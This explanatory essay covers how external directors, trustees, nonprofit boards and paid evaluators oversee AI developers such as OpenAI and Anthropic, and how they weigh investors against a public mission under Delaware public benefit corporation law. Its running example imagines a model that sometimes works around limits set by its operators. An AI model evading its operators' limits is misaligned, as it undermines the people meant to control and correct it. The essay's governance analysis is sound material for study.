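# External directors and reviewers of AI developers: duties to funders and to a public mission

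## Who the external directors and reviewers are, and what each of them owes

External directors and reviewers of AI developers are outsiders who oversee how a company builds and releases AI models. Some sit on the company's board, some choose its board members, and some test its models under contract. They matter most at companies that have promised to serve the public and have also raised money from investors. The two best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. An overseer at such a company may find that what investors want conflicts with the company's public mission. Lawyers, investors and AI safety researchers disagree about how often that happens and how well law, company structure and contracts deal with it.

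Suppose a developer has finished a profitable new model. Customers are waiting, and a rival will launch within weeks. An outside group it hired to look for dangerous behaviour reports that the model sometimes works around the limits its operators set, and that nobody yet knows why. Finding out would take two more months. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told Time in 2024 that a company gains a clear economic advantage from having the best model on the market early, and that the longer its researchers test a model, the surer they can be that a launch is safe. He called the two "at least theoretically in tension".

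Executives usually decide whether to release a model. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that at OpenAI an internal group assesses the risks, and the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether a model is safe enough to release. It is less clear who makes the final decision at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board on such questions. Most external directors and reviewers can therefore influence a release only indirectly, by supplying evidence, questioning the executives or replacing them. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's parent nonprofit, however, can halt a release directly.

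### The four roles

The director of a for-profit company is the most familiar kind of overseer. In a 2023 post about its own governance, Anthropic wrote that stockholders usually elect the directors and may remove or sue them, and that companies often pay directors in shares so that they gain when stockholders do. An external director is neither an executive nor an employee of the company. Anthropic's external directors include Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report of October 2026, Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee.

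Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for someone else's benefit. Care means finding out enough before deciding, and loyalty means keeping one's own gain out of the decision. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) illustrates how strict loyalty can be with an old New York case in which one of two business partners quietly took a valuable new lease for himself, and the court made him share it. But the duty governs how directors decide far more than what they decide. A director who reads the testers' report, questions the engineers and then votes to launch has probably met it, even if the launch goes badly.

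People often assume that a director whom an investor put on the board owes that investor something special. He owes his duty to the company and to its stockholders as a body. Investors do bargain for seats, and Anthropic created one in 2023 so that the views of its newer investors would be "directly represented". Before the company's stock market listing in November 2026 Yasmin Razavi held the seat that voting preferred stockholders fill, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, an account of the company's charter on the forum LessWrong. A seat of this kind brings an investor's outlook into the room, but it gives the investor no claim on the director's vote. If a fund wanted a quick launch to lift the price of shares it was about to sell, and the company as a whole would do better to wait, the fund's nominee would have to put the company first. (Such a nominee is often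 a partner in the fund as well, and then owes a second duty to the fund's own backers. That is a real clash, but it comes from holding two posts.)

The same rule applies to directors chosen by a mission-minded body. Israel told Time that the directors elected by Anthropic's trust still owe fiduciary obligations to its stockholders. But TheWrap's 2023 article *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* points out that these directors will not easily forget who nominated them, or why. Directors who want another term have a further reason to keep this in mind.

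Stokel-Walker reports that the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with its own board, appoints and removes every director of the business, OpenAI Group PBC, and owns 26% of it. A nonprofit has no owners who could receive its surplus, and its directors owe their duty to the organisation and its charitable purpose. In most nonprofits of this kind, the sitting directors fill vacancies themselves, so investors have no vote. Donors and intended beneficiaries generally cannot sue if the directors neglect the purpose. Latsonas explains that enforcement falls largely to state attorneys general.

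A Foundation director who read the testers' report could give very little weight to two months of lost sales. Those sales would still matter somewhat, because the Foundation's stake gains value as the business grows and many of its directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

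Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a role similar to that of OpenAI's nonprofit board. It has places for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and can appoint and remove four of its seven directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by the outside lawyers who designed the trust, explains that it is a "purpose trust", which serves a purpose, whereas most trusts serve particular people. Its purpose mirrors the company's, so the trustees must use their powers to see that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission. A trustee who defended the mission but took no account of stockholders would be neglecting part of that duty.

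Anthropic's board picked the first trustees. Since then, the sitting trustees have chosen new ones for one-year terms after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. The Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined recently, as Jeremy Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Under the 2023 terms that Morley and colleagues describe, the company can enforce the trust in court, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Morley and colleagues mention no such right for the public, so only the company and its investors might be able to hold trustees to account for doing too little for humanity.

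The trustees also cannot hold back a model themselves. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no such power in the 2026 prospectus. The trustees work through the directors they elect. Anthropic expected the trustees to stay out of ordinary commercial strategy and focus on extreme events, for instance by making sure the leadership had reason to check future models for catastrophic risks before racing to be first to market.

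The testing group in the example is not part of this structure. Reviewers of AI models include nonprofits such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, as well as commercial firms and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. A newer kind is the embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access close to an employee's. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic as willing to host such evaluators whatever its competitors do.

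A company that commissions a review picks the reviewer and normally supplies the money, or at least the access and computing time. It can also let the arrangement lapse. The reviewer owes the company what the contract requires, typically competent performance of the agreed tests and silence about trade secrets. Taking the company's money does not make the reviewer its fiduciary, who must put the company's interests first. A contract could create that duty, and also acting as the company's agent might, but ordinary testing work does not. The group in the example can therefore write a blunt report that makes the company miss its launch date without breaching any legal duty of loyalty.

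An external reviewer normally owes no fiduciary duty to the public, so a report that holds back criticism would not breach one. The client controls the reviewer's next fee, access to the next model and future work with the client, and other developers may hear that the reviewer is difficult. Refusing payment removes only part of the pressure to please the client, because the reviewer still needs access to the model.

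The usual terms of the four roles compare as follows.

| Role | Who appoints | Who pays | Who can end the appointment | Where the duty comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director of a for-profit company | Stockholders, or whoever holds the votes for that seat | The company, often partly in shares | Those who hold the votes for that seat | Fiduciary law: owed to the company and its stockholders as a body |
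| Director of a controlling nonprofit | Usually the sitting directors | The nonprofit, if it pays at all | Usually the fellow directors; in serious cases a court | Fiduciary law: owed to the nonprofit and its charitable purpose |
| Trustee who elects directors (Anthropic's model) | The company at first, then the sitting trustees | Any fee must come from elsewhere, since the trust's shares earn nothing | Fellow trustees, who can decline to renew a one-year term | The trust: a fiduciary duty to pursue its stated purpose |
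| Contracted reviewer | Usually the company's management | The company, a donor or a government | The company, by ending the contract or the access | Contract: the agreed work and confidentiality |

### Why a public mission came with investors

Both OpenAI's business and Anthropic are public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC sells shares and may pay dividends like other for-profit companies, but its directors must balance three considerations. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, describes these as the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit written into its charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

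An ordinary board could also delay the launch in the example if it judged that an accident would cost the stockholders more than the wait. A PBC's board can delay it even when it expects the stockholders to end up poorer, or it can weigh the risk and launch. The directors must take all the interests into account, but nothing fixes how much weight each one gets. This is consistent with both Israel's description of the form as "a flexibility, not a mandate" and a prospectus statement to investors that the company is "required to balance".

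Greg Curtis, who directs the nonprofit shareholder of the clothing company Patagonia (itself a PBC), told Latsonas that such vague duties let a board shield its decisions from real scrutiny by appealing to several competing aims. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that the PBC form allows directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public, and it offered the trust as its remedy.

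Both companies needed investors because frontier models cost so much. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its founders saw investors as a danger. Its charter excluded private gain, and Sam Altman, now its chief executive, said in 2017 that OpenAI never wanted to make decisions for the benefit of shareholders. By 2019, as Latsonas recounts, Altman had found that he could not raise enough money through a nonprofit, which cannot offer investors a share of its profits. OpenAI therefore set up a for-profit arm with capped returns under the nonprofit's control. In October 2025 it replaced that arrangement with a public benefit corporation in which investors hold ordinary stock.

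Anthropic's founders, who came from OpenAI, took investors' money from the start. They reasoned that useful safety research requires studying the most advanced models, and that a company can push its rivals towards better practice only if it is a serious competitor itself. Morley and colleagues report that the founders believed Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and committed to roughly $800 billion of computing.

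This theory makes the overseers' work harder. If sales pay for safety research, a director who votes to release early can sincerely cite the mission as a reason. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, a research group, described the extreme case to Time, in which the company runs short of money and its board has to choose between collapse and some compromise with a large technology firm. A director could accept the compromise out of loyalty to the stockholders or to the mission, and an outsider would have trouble telling which.

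Anthropic said in 2023 that public benefit and commercial success do not conflict in most day-to-day decisions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that three years later, in a filing for prospective investors, the company acknowledged that its structure could lead to decisions at odds with its financial interests, even in the long term. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic also warned that its mission might cause it to delay or abandon opportunities. Companies put such warnings in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The warnings are good evidence that Anthropic's lawyers consider the conflict possible, but weak evidence of what its board would do about the two months of testing.

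### Role conflict and conflict of interest

The psychologist Robert Kahn and his colleagues wrote the classic account of role conflict in *Organizational Stress* (1964). In their account, role conflict arises when the people around an office-holder have different expectations of how he should do his job, and meeting one set makes it harder to meet another. The office-holder need not be weak or greedy. A foreman whose managers want more output and whose crew want a slower line is in role conflict however honest he is.

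A conflict of interest, by contrast, is a personal stake, such as shares, fees or a hoped-for job, that could bias a person's judgement in a role. The test is whether removing the stake would remove the difficulty. If a director of the company in the example holds share options, she has a conflict of interest over the launch, and selling the options would end it. She would still have a legal duty to weigh investors' expectation of a launch against the public's expectation of caution. Anthropic's trustees hold no shares, but the purpose of their trust still requires them to look after both profit and mission.

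The testing group faces both problems. It has a role conflict because the client hopes for a report it can accept while everyone else hopes for a candid one. It also has a conflict of interest because it wants to be hired again.

Personal stakes and role conflicts also call for different remedies. Disclosure, divestment and recusal (stepping aside from a vote) deal with personal stakes. Recusal works when one board member has a stake and the others do not, but it doesn't help when every member has to balance the same opposing claims, because whoever takes over the decision faces the same difficulty. Role conflict calls for a rule about which claim prevails, or for separate offices so that no one has to answer both. OpenAI has adopted some of both. The mission is meant to take priority in its safety and security decisions, as Latsonas notes, and Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security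 Committee, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's.

The field is small, though, and the same people move between these roles. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was one of Anthropic's first trustees. He resigned before joining the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024, and in September 2026 he became a director of the OpenAI Foundation. He also attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. If he thought, as a Foundation director, that a launch should wait, and the company's directors thought the delay would do the mission too much harm, a rule against owning shares would not settle what he should do.

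## Three views on whether overseers can serve both funders and the public

Lawyers and researchers disagree about what an overseer in Christiano's position is likely to do. Critics of OpenAI's restructuring expect investors to prevail eventually, even if the overseer means well. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, accept that this could happen but worry more about overseers whom investors cannot dismiss. The lawyers who designed Anthropic's trust think good rules can make the position workable, and so does a large group of researchers who want outside auditors to examine AI companies.

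### The funder prevails

Pessimists argue that a company can reward its directors for raising profit but not for benefiting humanity, because nobody can measure how much good it has done. An overseer who defends the mission therefore earns nothing by it, while many of the people he works with stand to lose. Fried and Reiter (2026) call this argument the "standard critique" in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*.

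Fried and Reiter draw on several other scholars to identify those people. Gad Weiss observes that venture capitalists usually supply money in stages, so they can use the next instalment as leverage to make safety a lower priority. A large technology company that has become a partner can also press for this, as can an indispensable founder. A 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review* adds employees who hold shares, expects them to care more about profit than about the mission, and concludes that a drift towards profit may be inevitable.

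In the example of the delayed launch, all of these people would want to complain to the directors during the two months of extra testing. The investors could postpone the next funding round, and the engineers could point out that their shares were losing value. A director who resisted them all might face the same pressure over the next model a few months later. Fried and Reiter also cite Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir, who think that directors appointed for the public's sake usually have little more than symbolic influence, because they lack the backing of stockholders and money.

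A coalition of legal scholars, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees applied this reasoning to OpenAI in an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Not For Private Gain (April 2025). OpenAI was then proposing to hand control of its business to a public benefit corporation and leave the nonprofit with charitable work in fields such as health and education. The signatories argued that OpenAI's founders had foreseen the conflict. The founders thought they had to build the most advanced AI themselves to influence how it turned out, but they knew that competing would sometimes work against the mission, so they made the business legally subordinate to it.

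The coalition argues that a duty to balance the interests of investors and the public would protect the public less well than a nonprofit's duty to its purpose. Attorneys general can enforce a nonprofit's purpose, but only stockholders can sue the directors of a PBC over how they have balanced its aims, and stockholders have strong financial reasons to prefer returns. A director therefore risks a lawsuit mainly for giving investors too little.

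OpenAI changed the plan, and the attorneys general obtained twenty concessions. The Not For Private Gain coalition's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the result a substantial improvement. The concessions include giving the mission priority in safety and security decisions and giving the Foundation the power to halt a release. As written, they address much of the April letter. The coalition's remaining doubts are about whether the people who hold these powers will use them.

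The coalition worried mainly about the overlap between the two boards, which lets most of the directors appoint and dismiss themselves. These directors must keep track of which role they are acting in and whom they owe duties to in that role. The coalition thought even well-informed and conscientious directors acting in good faith would find this hard to do consistently. If they came to think mainly as directors of the business, the Foundation's power over appointments would mean almost nothing. The attorneys general require them to attend yearly training on their two sets of duties.

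The coalition also objected to letting OpenAI's other shareholders dismiss directors of the business by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. Those shareholders could use this power to remove directors they thought too devoted to the mission. The coalition also objected to the Foundation's warrant, a right to receive more shares if the company's shares rise at least tenfold in value within fifteen years. It feared that the warrant would lead the Foundation to favour speed and might bias its Safety and Security Committee. Moving a director off the company's board would not remove that incentive, since the Foundation holds the warrant.

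A later update, Not For Private Gain (2026), adds a more practical problem. The members of the Safety and Security Committee are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the business, although it had hired people to give away money. Without staff, committee members would have to rely largely on what the company tells them about a model. They could then approve a risky release even if investors put no pressure on them.

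The coalition believes that a clear legal priority for the mission, backed by active attorneys general and a properly staffed committee, could do some good. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website from October 2026, is less hopeful. The campaigners had complained to California's attorney general in May that OpenAI's board structure did not protect independent oversight. The *Report Card* argues that it was never realistic to expect the company to put its mission ahead of profit, even though the law and the agreement require it. Christiano's appointment raised the number of Foundation directors with no seat on the company's board from one to two, out of eleven, which the *Report Card* calls the bare minimum.

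They describe the overlapping boards as a "structural conflict of interest", although in Kahn's sense the overlap is a role conflict. They also allege personal conflicts of interest, since some directors have stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI.

The pressure on reviewers comes mainly from the hope of another contract. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks funding them with money from a charity largely moves the problem elsewhere. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) responds to an open letter in which the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, asked AI companies to rely on evaluators who are "meaningfully independent".

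Bak-Coleman traced who funds the Forum's members and where their staff have worked. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and also give to charities, many of them linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that pays for much AI safety research. The charities then fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight and previously advised OpenAI and worked for one of these charities.

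Bak-Coleman judges whether such ties matter by a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would trust the assessment materially less. He asks readers to imagine an oil company whose evaluators depend on a charity endowed with oil money. He expects the reply that some donors have given their shares away and that former employees have sold theirs. He answers that he is criticising the structure, whatever the individuals in it have done, and that the public has to be able to believe in an evaluator's independence. His claim is narrower than an accusation that evaluators bias their findings, because an honest evaluator could still fail the test.

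### The overseer is the danger

Fried and Reiter start from the same missing incentive. They study what they call mission guardians, people whom investors did not choose and who may override investors for the sake of the mission. A company that installs guardians believes that it should be run partly for society's benefit and that directors chosen by investors cannot be trusted to do so. It must also believe that the guardians will represent society well, which Fried and Reiter dispute. They call guardians "agents without principals". Investors can replace an ordinary director who performs badly, but guardians choose their own colleagues and successors, so nobody outside the group can replace them.

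The standard critique is that guardians will be timid because they are not rewarded for serving the mission well. Fried and Reiter point out that the lack of rewards could equally make them reckless. A guardian loses nothing by serving the mission badly, and the mission is vague enough that he may read his own political causes into it. Guardians owe legal duties, but in the companies Fried and Reiter examine, those duties let them put the mission ahead of profit.

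On their account, this gets worse over time. A company that sets up such a board knows the first members and probably trusts them, but it cannot know who will hold the seats after members have chosen their successors several times, or what the world will look like by then. At the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, the independent directors and the owner, Unilever, kept their disputes private for about two decades before they fell out publicly in 2021.

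Fried and Reiter do not count harm to investors as failure if it advances the mission, since guardians exist to make that trade-off. They fear "double trouble", in which guardians hurt investors and also set back the mission as the guardians themselves understand it. Suppose the directors in the example, alarmed by the testers' report, cancelled the model. The engineers might take their knowledge to a rival, which might launch a similar model after less testing. The investors would have lost their money and the public would be less safe. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians caused double trouble at Ben & Jerry's in 2021 and at OpenAI in 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman and he returned within days.

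Their argument does not apply to every company that a foundation or trust controls. The trust behind the chocolate maker Hershey exists to support a school and needs Hershey's profits to do so. The foundation that controls the drug company Novo Nordisk likewise needs dividends to pay for medical research. Patagonia and the engineering firm Bosch have owners with a mission but no outside investors whose interests could conflict with it. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies, Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic, that took money from profit-seeking investors and then let self-appointed people override them for a mission sharply at odds with profit.

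Anthropic differs from the other two because a large enough supermajority of its stockholders can amend the trust without the trustees' consent, and so, presumably, dismiss the trustees and the directors they elected. Fried and Reiter call this a kill switch. They think it would work mainly as a deterrent, since trustees who know about it will avoid steps that almost every stockholder would strongly oppose. If the trustees took such a step anyway, the stockholders could remove them before the damage spread.

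One objection is that stockholders would use the switch exactly when the mission became expensive. Fried and Reiter reply that enough investors for a supermajority are unlikely to oppose the trustees strongly when humanity really is in danger. Even investors who did might hold back for fear of public anger or government action. Anthropic's seven founders also own shares, a little under 2% each in early 2026, and a supermajority would be harder to assemble if they were willing to give up some profit. Fried and Reiter conclude that investors are most likely to act when the trustees are behaving unreasonably and few outsiders would object to their removal.

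This reply is convincing when everyone can see the danger. In the example, however, the testers know only that the model sometimes works around its limits, and they need the two months to find out why. Stockholders would be weighing a certain loss of sales against a danger that may not exist. Some might well consider the delay unreasonable, and a trustee who expected that reaction might not press for it. The switch could then influence a launch even if no one used or mentioned it.

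Fried and Reiter concede most of this. They write that a kill switch makes it more likely that guardians will do too little, and that it would considerably weaken their ability to protect society. They also say that they do not know whether society is better off with guardians at OpenAI whom investors cannot dismiss. Their case for the switch is chiefly a case about the risk to investors and about what companies will agree to. After the trouble at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, Fried and Reiter expect any company that installs guardians in future to copy Anthropic. (Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes they discuss.)

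For the near future, Fried and Reiter are closer to the pessimists than their thesis suggests. They doubt that OpenAI's present directors will do too much. The company presumably chose them partly because it expected them to behave differently from their predecessors. Rivals have caught up, so slowing OpenAI down would do the public less good than it once might have, and its engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. The Foundation's directors can also give more money to causes they favour when the business does well. Fried and Reiter also draw a lesson for governments that guardians at one or two companies will achieve little if companies without guardians rush to take the business those companies turn down.

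### Design can make the conflict workable

The designers of Anthropic's trust wanted to guard against both dangers by giving directors the accountability that the PBC form lacks and an incentive. A director chosen by trustees with no financial stake depends on those trustees for another term, and they gain nothing from an early launch.

The trustees themselves might still be timid, ill-informed or reckless. Morley and colleagues describe several safeguards against this. The trustees serve one-year terms, so they must reassess one another regularly. They can also ask the company for any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, which partly answers the complaint that part-time overseers know only what management tells them. The company can refuse in some cases, for example to keep customers' information confidential or to avoid an expense far out of proportion to the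 benefit.

Morley and colleagues call the stockholders' power to amend the trust a "failsafe". They add that the supermajority needed to use it grows over time, which is important for the quarrel with Fried and Reiter. The trustees' power also grew gradually, from one board seat to a majority as years passed or the company raised more money. Nobody could know at the start whether the trustees would do the job well, so the stockholders could get out of the arrangement fairly easily. As the company gained experience and its technology became more powerful, it would need to be more firmly committed, so leaving would become harder.

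Fried and Reiter's argument suggests a reason to lower the threshold for dismissal over time instead. If self-selected guardians become less predictable as the founding members leave, a rising threshold makes them hardest to dismiss when investors know least about them. The designers can answer that a trust stockholders could easily abolish would be of little use once the models were really dangerous. Morley and colleagues themselves described the scheme as a kind of experiment.

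*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) makes the equivalent case for reviewers. Several of its more than forty contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models. The paper argues that customers, insurers and governments need to know whether a company's safety claims are true. The company cannot simply publish everything, because some details are legitimately secret and many need an expert to interpret them. Companies in other industries have a poor record of checking their own work, and governments may lack the expertise, staff or speed to do all the checking themselves. Brundage and colleagues therefore argue that private auditors should see the confidential material and publish conclusions that other people can rely on.

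They think the auditor's dependence on the client is a serious problem that rules can reduce. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships so that readers could decide how far to discount a report, though the financial stake would remain. Standard terms of engagement would discourage companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, because a company would gain less by switching if every auditor insisted on the same access and the same right to publish. People moving between AI companies and auditors, in either direction, would have to wait out a cooling-off period, so that an auditor could not soften a report in the hope of joining the client the next month.

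None of these rules changes who pays the auditors. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent exploration of other payment models, which would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants who audit listed companies in the United States. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, so auditors would have something to fear besides losing a client.

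The paper also warns that even a wholly independent auditor can be wrong if it sees only what the company chooses to show it. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and at the highest they can rule out any deception large enough to matter. The paper places the best current practice at the first level and recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. These proposals would not have fully answered Bak-Coleman's complaint, because disclosing ties through shared donors does not remove those ties.

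Anthropic holds that company-funded evaluation is second best but should start anyway. In September 2026 it named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's staff are to look for weaknesses in Anthropic's newest models by attacking them, assess whether the models behave as intended, and test the safeguards around them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic is paying for the work directly. It said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, but no such fund exists yet.

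The case for going ahead is that Anthropic will keep releasing models while others argue about a fund, and an evaluator with an imperfect contract may still find a fault that nobody else would have found. A sceptic could reply that a temporary arrangement of this size tends to last, because once both companies have built teams around it, neither has much reason to press for a system in which somebody else chooses the evaluator.

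Accenture has a second tie to its client. According to Stanciuc, it is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A pooled fund could pay the evaluator's fee, but that relationship would remain. Addressing it would require a separate rule on what other business an evaluator and its client may do together, like those that already limit which services accountants can sell to companies they audit.

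### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about facts, starting with what the law requires of directors. The pessimists hold that a duty to balance profit against mission favours investors, because only they can sue to enforce it. Fried and Reiter think the same duty gives investors hardly any protection, because a court will accept almost any balance struck by an informed and disinterested director. Such a loose rule might in practice favour whoever can appoint and remove directors.

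This raises a second question about who holds the powers of appointment and the money. The two sides can disagree about how much the same clause matters. The coalition behind the open letter regards the shareholders' right to dismiss a third of OpenAI's directors in a year as a real threat to the mission. Fried and Reiter mention the same right but conclude that little stops OpenAI's guardians from harming investors. Whether shareholders could ever gather the votes to use such a right depends on who owns the shares.

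It is also unclear how overseers behave under pressure. If the pessimists are right, overseers will usually give way before a disagreement costs investors much, and outsiders will seldom hear of it. Fried and Reiter expect long periods of calm with an occasional rupture that harms everyone involved. The defenders of careful design hope for delays and compromises that both sides can accept. A quiet year is therefore weak evidence for any of these views. The most informative cases are those in which a director acted against investors and the outcome is known.

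A fourth question is whether payment changes a reviewer's findings. It is easily confused with whether payment damages the public's trust, which is the subject of Bak-Coleman's argument. Anthropic's decision to start now with its own money is easier to defend if paid reviewers report much the same things as unpaid ones, and harder if they leave out the worst findings. Other industries have studied how payment affects findings for decades, and their results bear on how useful a pooled fund would be.

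It is unclear whether safeguards from those industries will work for AI. Cooling-off periods and professional oversight developed in fields with many qualified people and settled standards. Stanciuc reported that when Accenture's appointment became public, no standards yet existed for what an embedded evaluator may see or must report. Brundage and colleagues want the number of AI auditors to grow quickly, but a cooling-off period would keep out some of the people who know the models best, at least for a while.

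## Whether the law makes directors put investors first

Delaware law governs the directors of both Anthropic and OpenAI. It rarely forces a director to put either investors or the public first. How much discretion a director has depends on the kind of organisation she serves.

### The ordinary company

Most Delaware companies, including Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet, have no public mission in their charters. Their executives may talk about serving the world and spend money on it, but that talk doesn't give directors a separate duty to anyone.

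Lawyers usually cite eBay v. Newmark, which the Delaware Court of Chancery decided in 2010. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled the classified-advertising site craigslist and kept almost all its listings free because they thought of it as a community service. eBay owned about 28% of the company and had started a rival site. To stop eBay from ever taking over, even after their deaths, the two men adopted a "poison pill", a plan that would dilute eBay's holding if it bought more shares. They said they were protecting craigslist's culture. Chancellor William Chandler struck the plan down. He held that directors who choose the for-profit form must promote the company's value for its stockholders, and that help for other people must eventually contribute to that value.

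Chandler did not order craigslist to charge for listings, and courts almost never second-guess business decisions of that kind. Under the "business judgment rule", a court presumes that directors acted properly if they informed themselves and had no personal stake. Newmark and Buckmaster lost because they used a takeover defence, which courts examine more closely, and could not show that it benefited stockholders. A board that delays an AI model can usually show that the delay benefits stockholders by pointing to the lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation that an accident would bring.

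The duty to stockholders is stricter when somebody offers to buy the company. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Twitter. Even if its directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong person to police public debate, he said, refusing his bid would have breached their duties because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. Delaware boards have some freedom to refuse a bid, though. Chandler himself let the directors of the gas supplier Airgas block one in 2011 because they honestly thought it was too low. Twitter's directors could hardly have said that if their own advisers thought the price generous.

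### What changes in a public benefit corporation

Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance the interests of investors, the interests of the people the company affects, and the public benefit. It sets no order of priority among the three and no rule for resolving a tie.

The same section protects the directors who do the balancing. A director meets her duties to the company and its stockholders if her decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Three directors might read the same testers' report and vote differently, one to launch the model, one to wait two months and one to cancel it. If all three have studied the report and none has a personal stake, a court would probably find that they have all done their duty. The duty to balance requires directors to consider the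 mission but leaves the result to them, whereas a duty to favour the mission would make at least one of those votes wrong.

Delaware's Section 365 also provides that owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when she balances the three interests. In an ordinary company, nobody treats shares as a conflict because they give a director the same interest as the stockholders she serves, but in a PBC they give her a personal reason to favour one of the interests she has to balance. Dario and Daniela Amodei, who both sit on Anthropic's board, and their five co-founders together owned about 10% of the company when it listed, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), a stake worth nearly $150 billion, or more than $20 billion each on average. Either Amodei could vote on a launch that would move the share price, and the shareholding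 alone would not remove the statute's protection.

Under a further clause, directors who get the balance wrong have not acted disloyally or in bad faith for that reason alone, unless they have a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. Delaware companies may excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most do, but they cannot excuse disloyalty or bad faith. A stockholder who proved that the board had ignored the public, or had ignored investors, might therefore win a court order about what the company does next but no money from the directors.

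The clearest difference so far between a PBC and an ordinary company concerns the sale of the company. According to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026), a Reuters explainer, a Delaware judge ruled earlier in 2026 that a PBC's board need not get the highest reasonable price when the company is up for sale. A PBC in Twitter's position could have considered what the buyer would do with the platform. There are very few other rulings. Etsy, an online craft marketplace, cited legal uncertainty as one reason for not becoming a PBC in 2017. Nobody can be sure how a court would treat a board's decision about whether to release a dangerous model, though the wording of section 365 suggests the court would defer heavily to the directors.

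Section 366 of the statute requires a PBC to give its stockholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must include the board's objectives for the public benefit and for the people the company affects, its standards for measuring progress, the facts about that progress, and an assessment of whether the company met the objectives. The board chooses both the objectives and the standards. The company need not publish the statement or hire anyone to check it unless its charter or bylaws require that. A board that wanted a favorable assessment could measure how many scientists use the company's models and leave out how often the models escape their limits.

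### Who can take the directors to court

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and section 367 sets a minimum holding. At an unlisted company the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. At a listed company they need 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026. Its shares closed that day at about $97.17, valuing the outstanding shares at roughly $1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Two per cent of that is $26 billion, which very few investors could afford. The $2 million alternative, which became available when the company listed, is about 13,000 times smaller and comes to about 20,600 shares at that price. OpenAI Group has not listed, so the 2% rule still applies there. At the $852 billion valuation reported in May 2026, a plaintiff would have needed about $17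 billion of stock.

Many of Anthropic's employees and early backers presumably hold $2 million of shares, and smaller holders can combine theirs. Some of them may care about the mission. Section 367 doesn't limit the right to sue to investors who want more profit, so an engineer with enough stock could sue on the grounds that the board had given safety too little weight. A campaign group could also buy shares in order to sue. But in a derivative suit, which a stockholder brings on the company's behalf, the plaintiff must generally have owned stock when the disputed decision was made, so the group would need to buy its shares before, say, a reckless launch.

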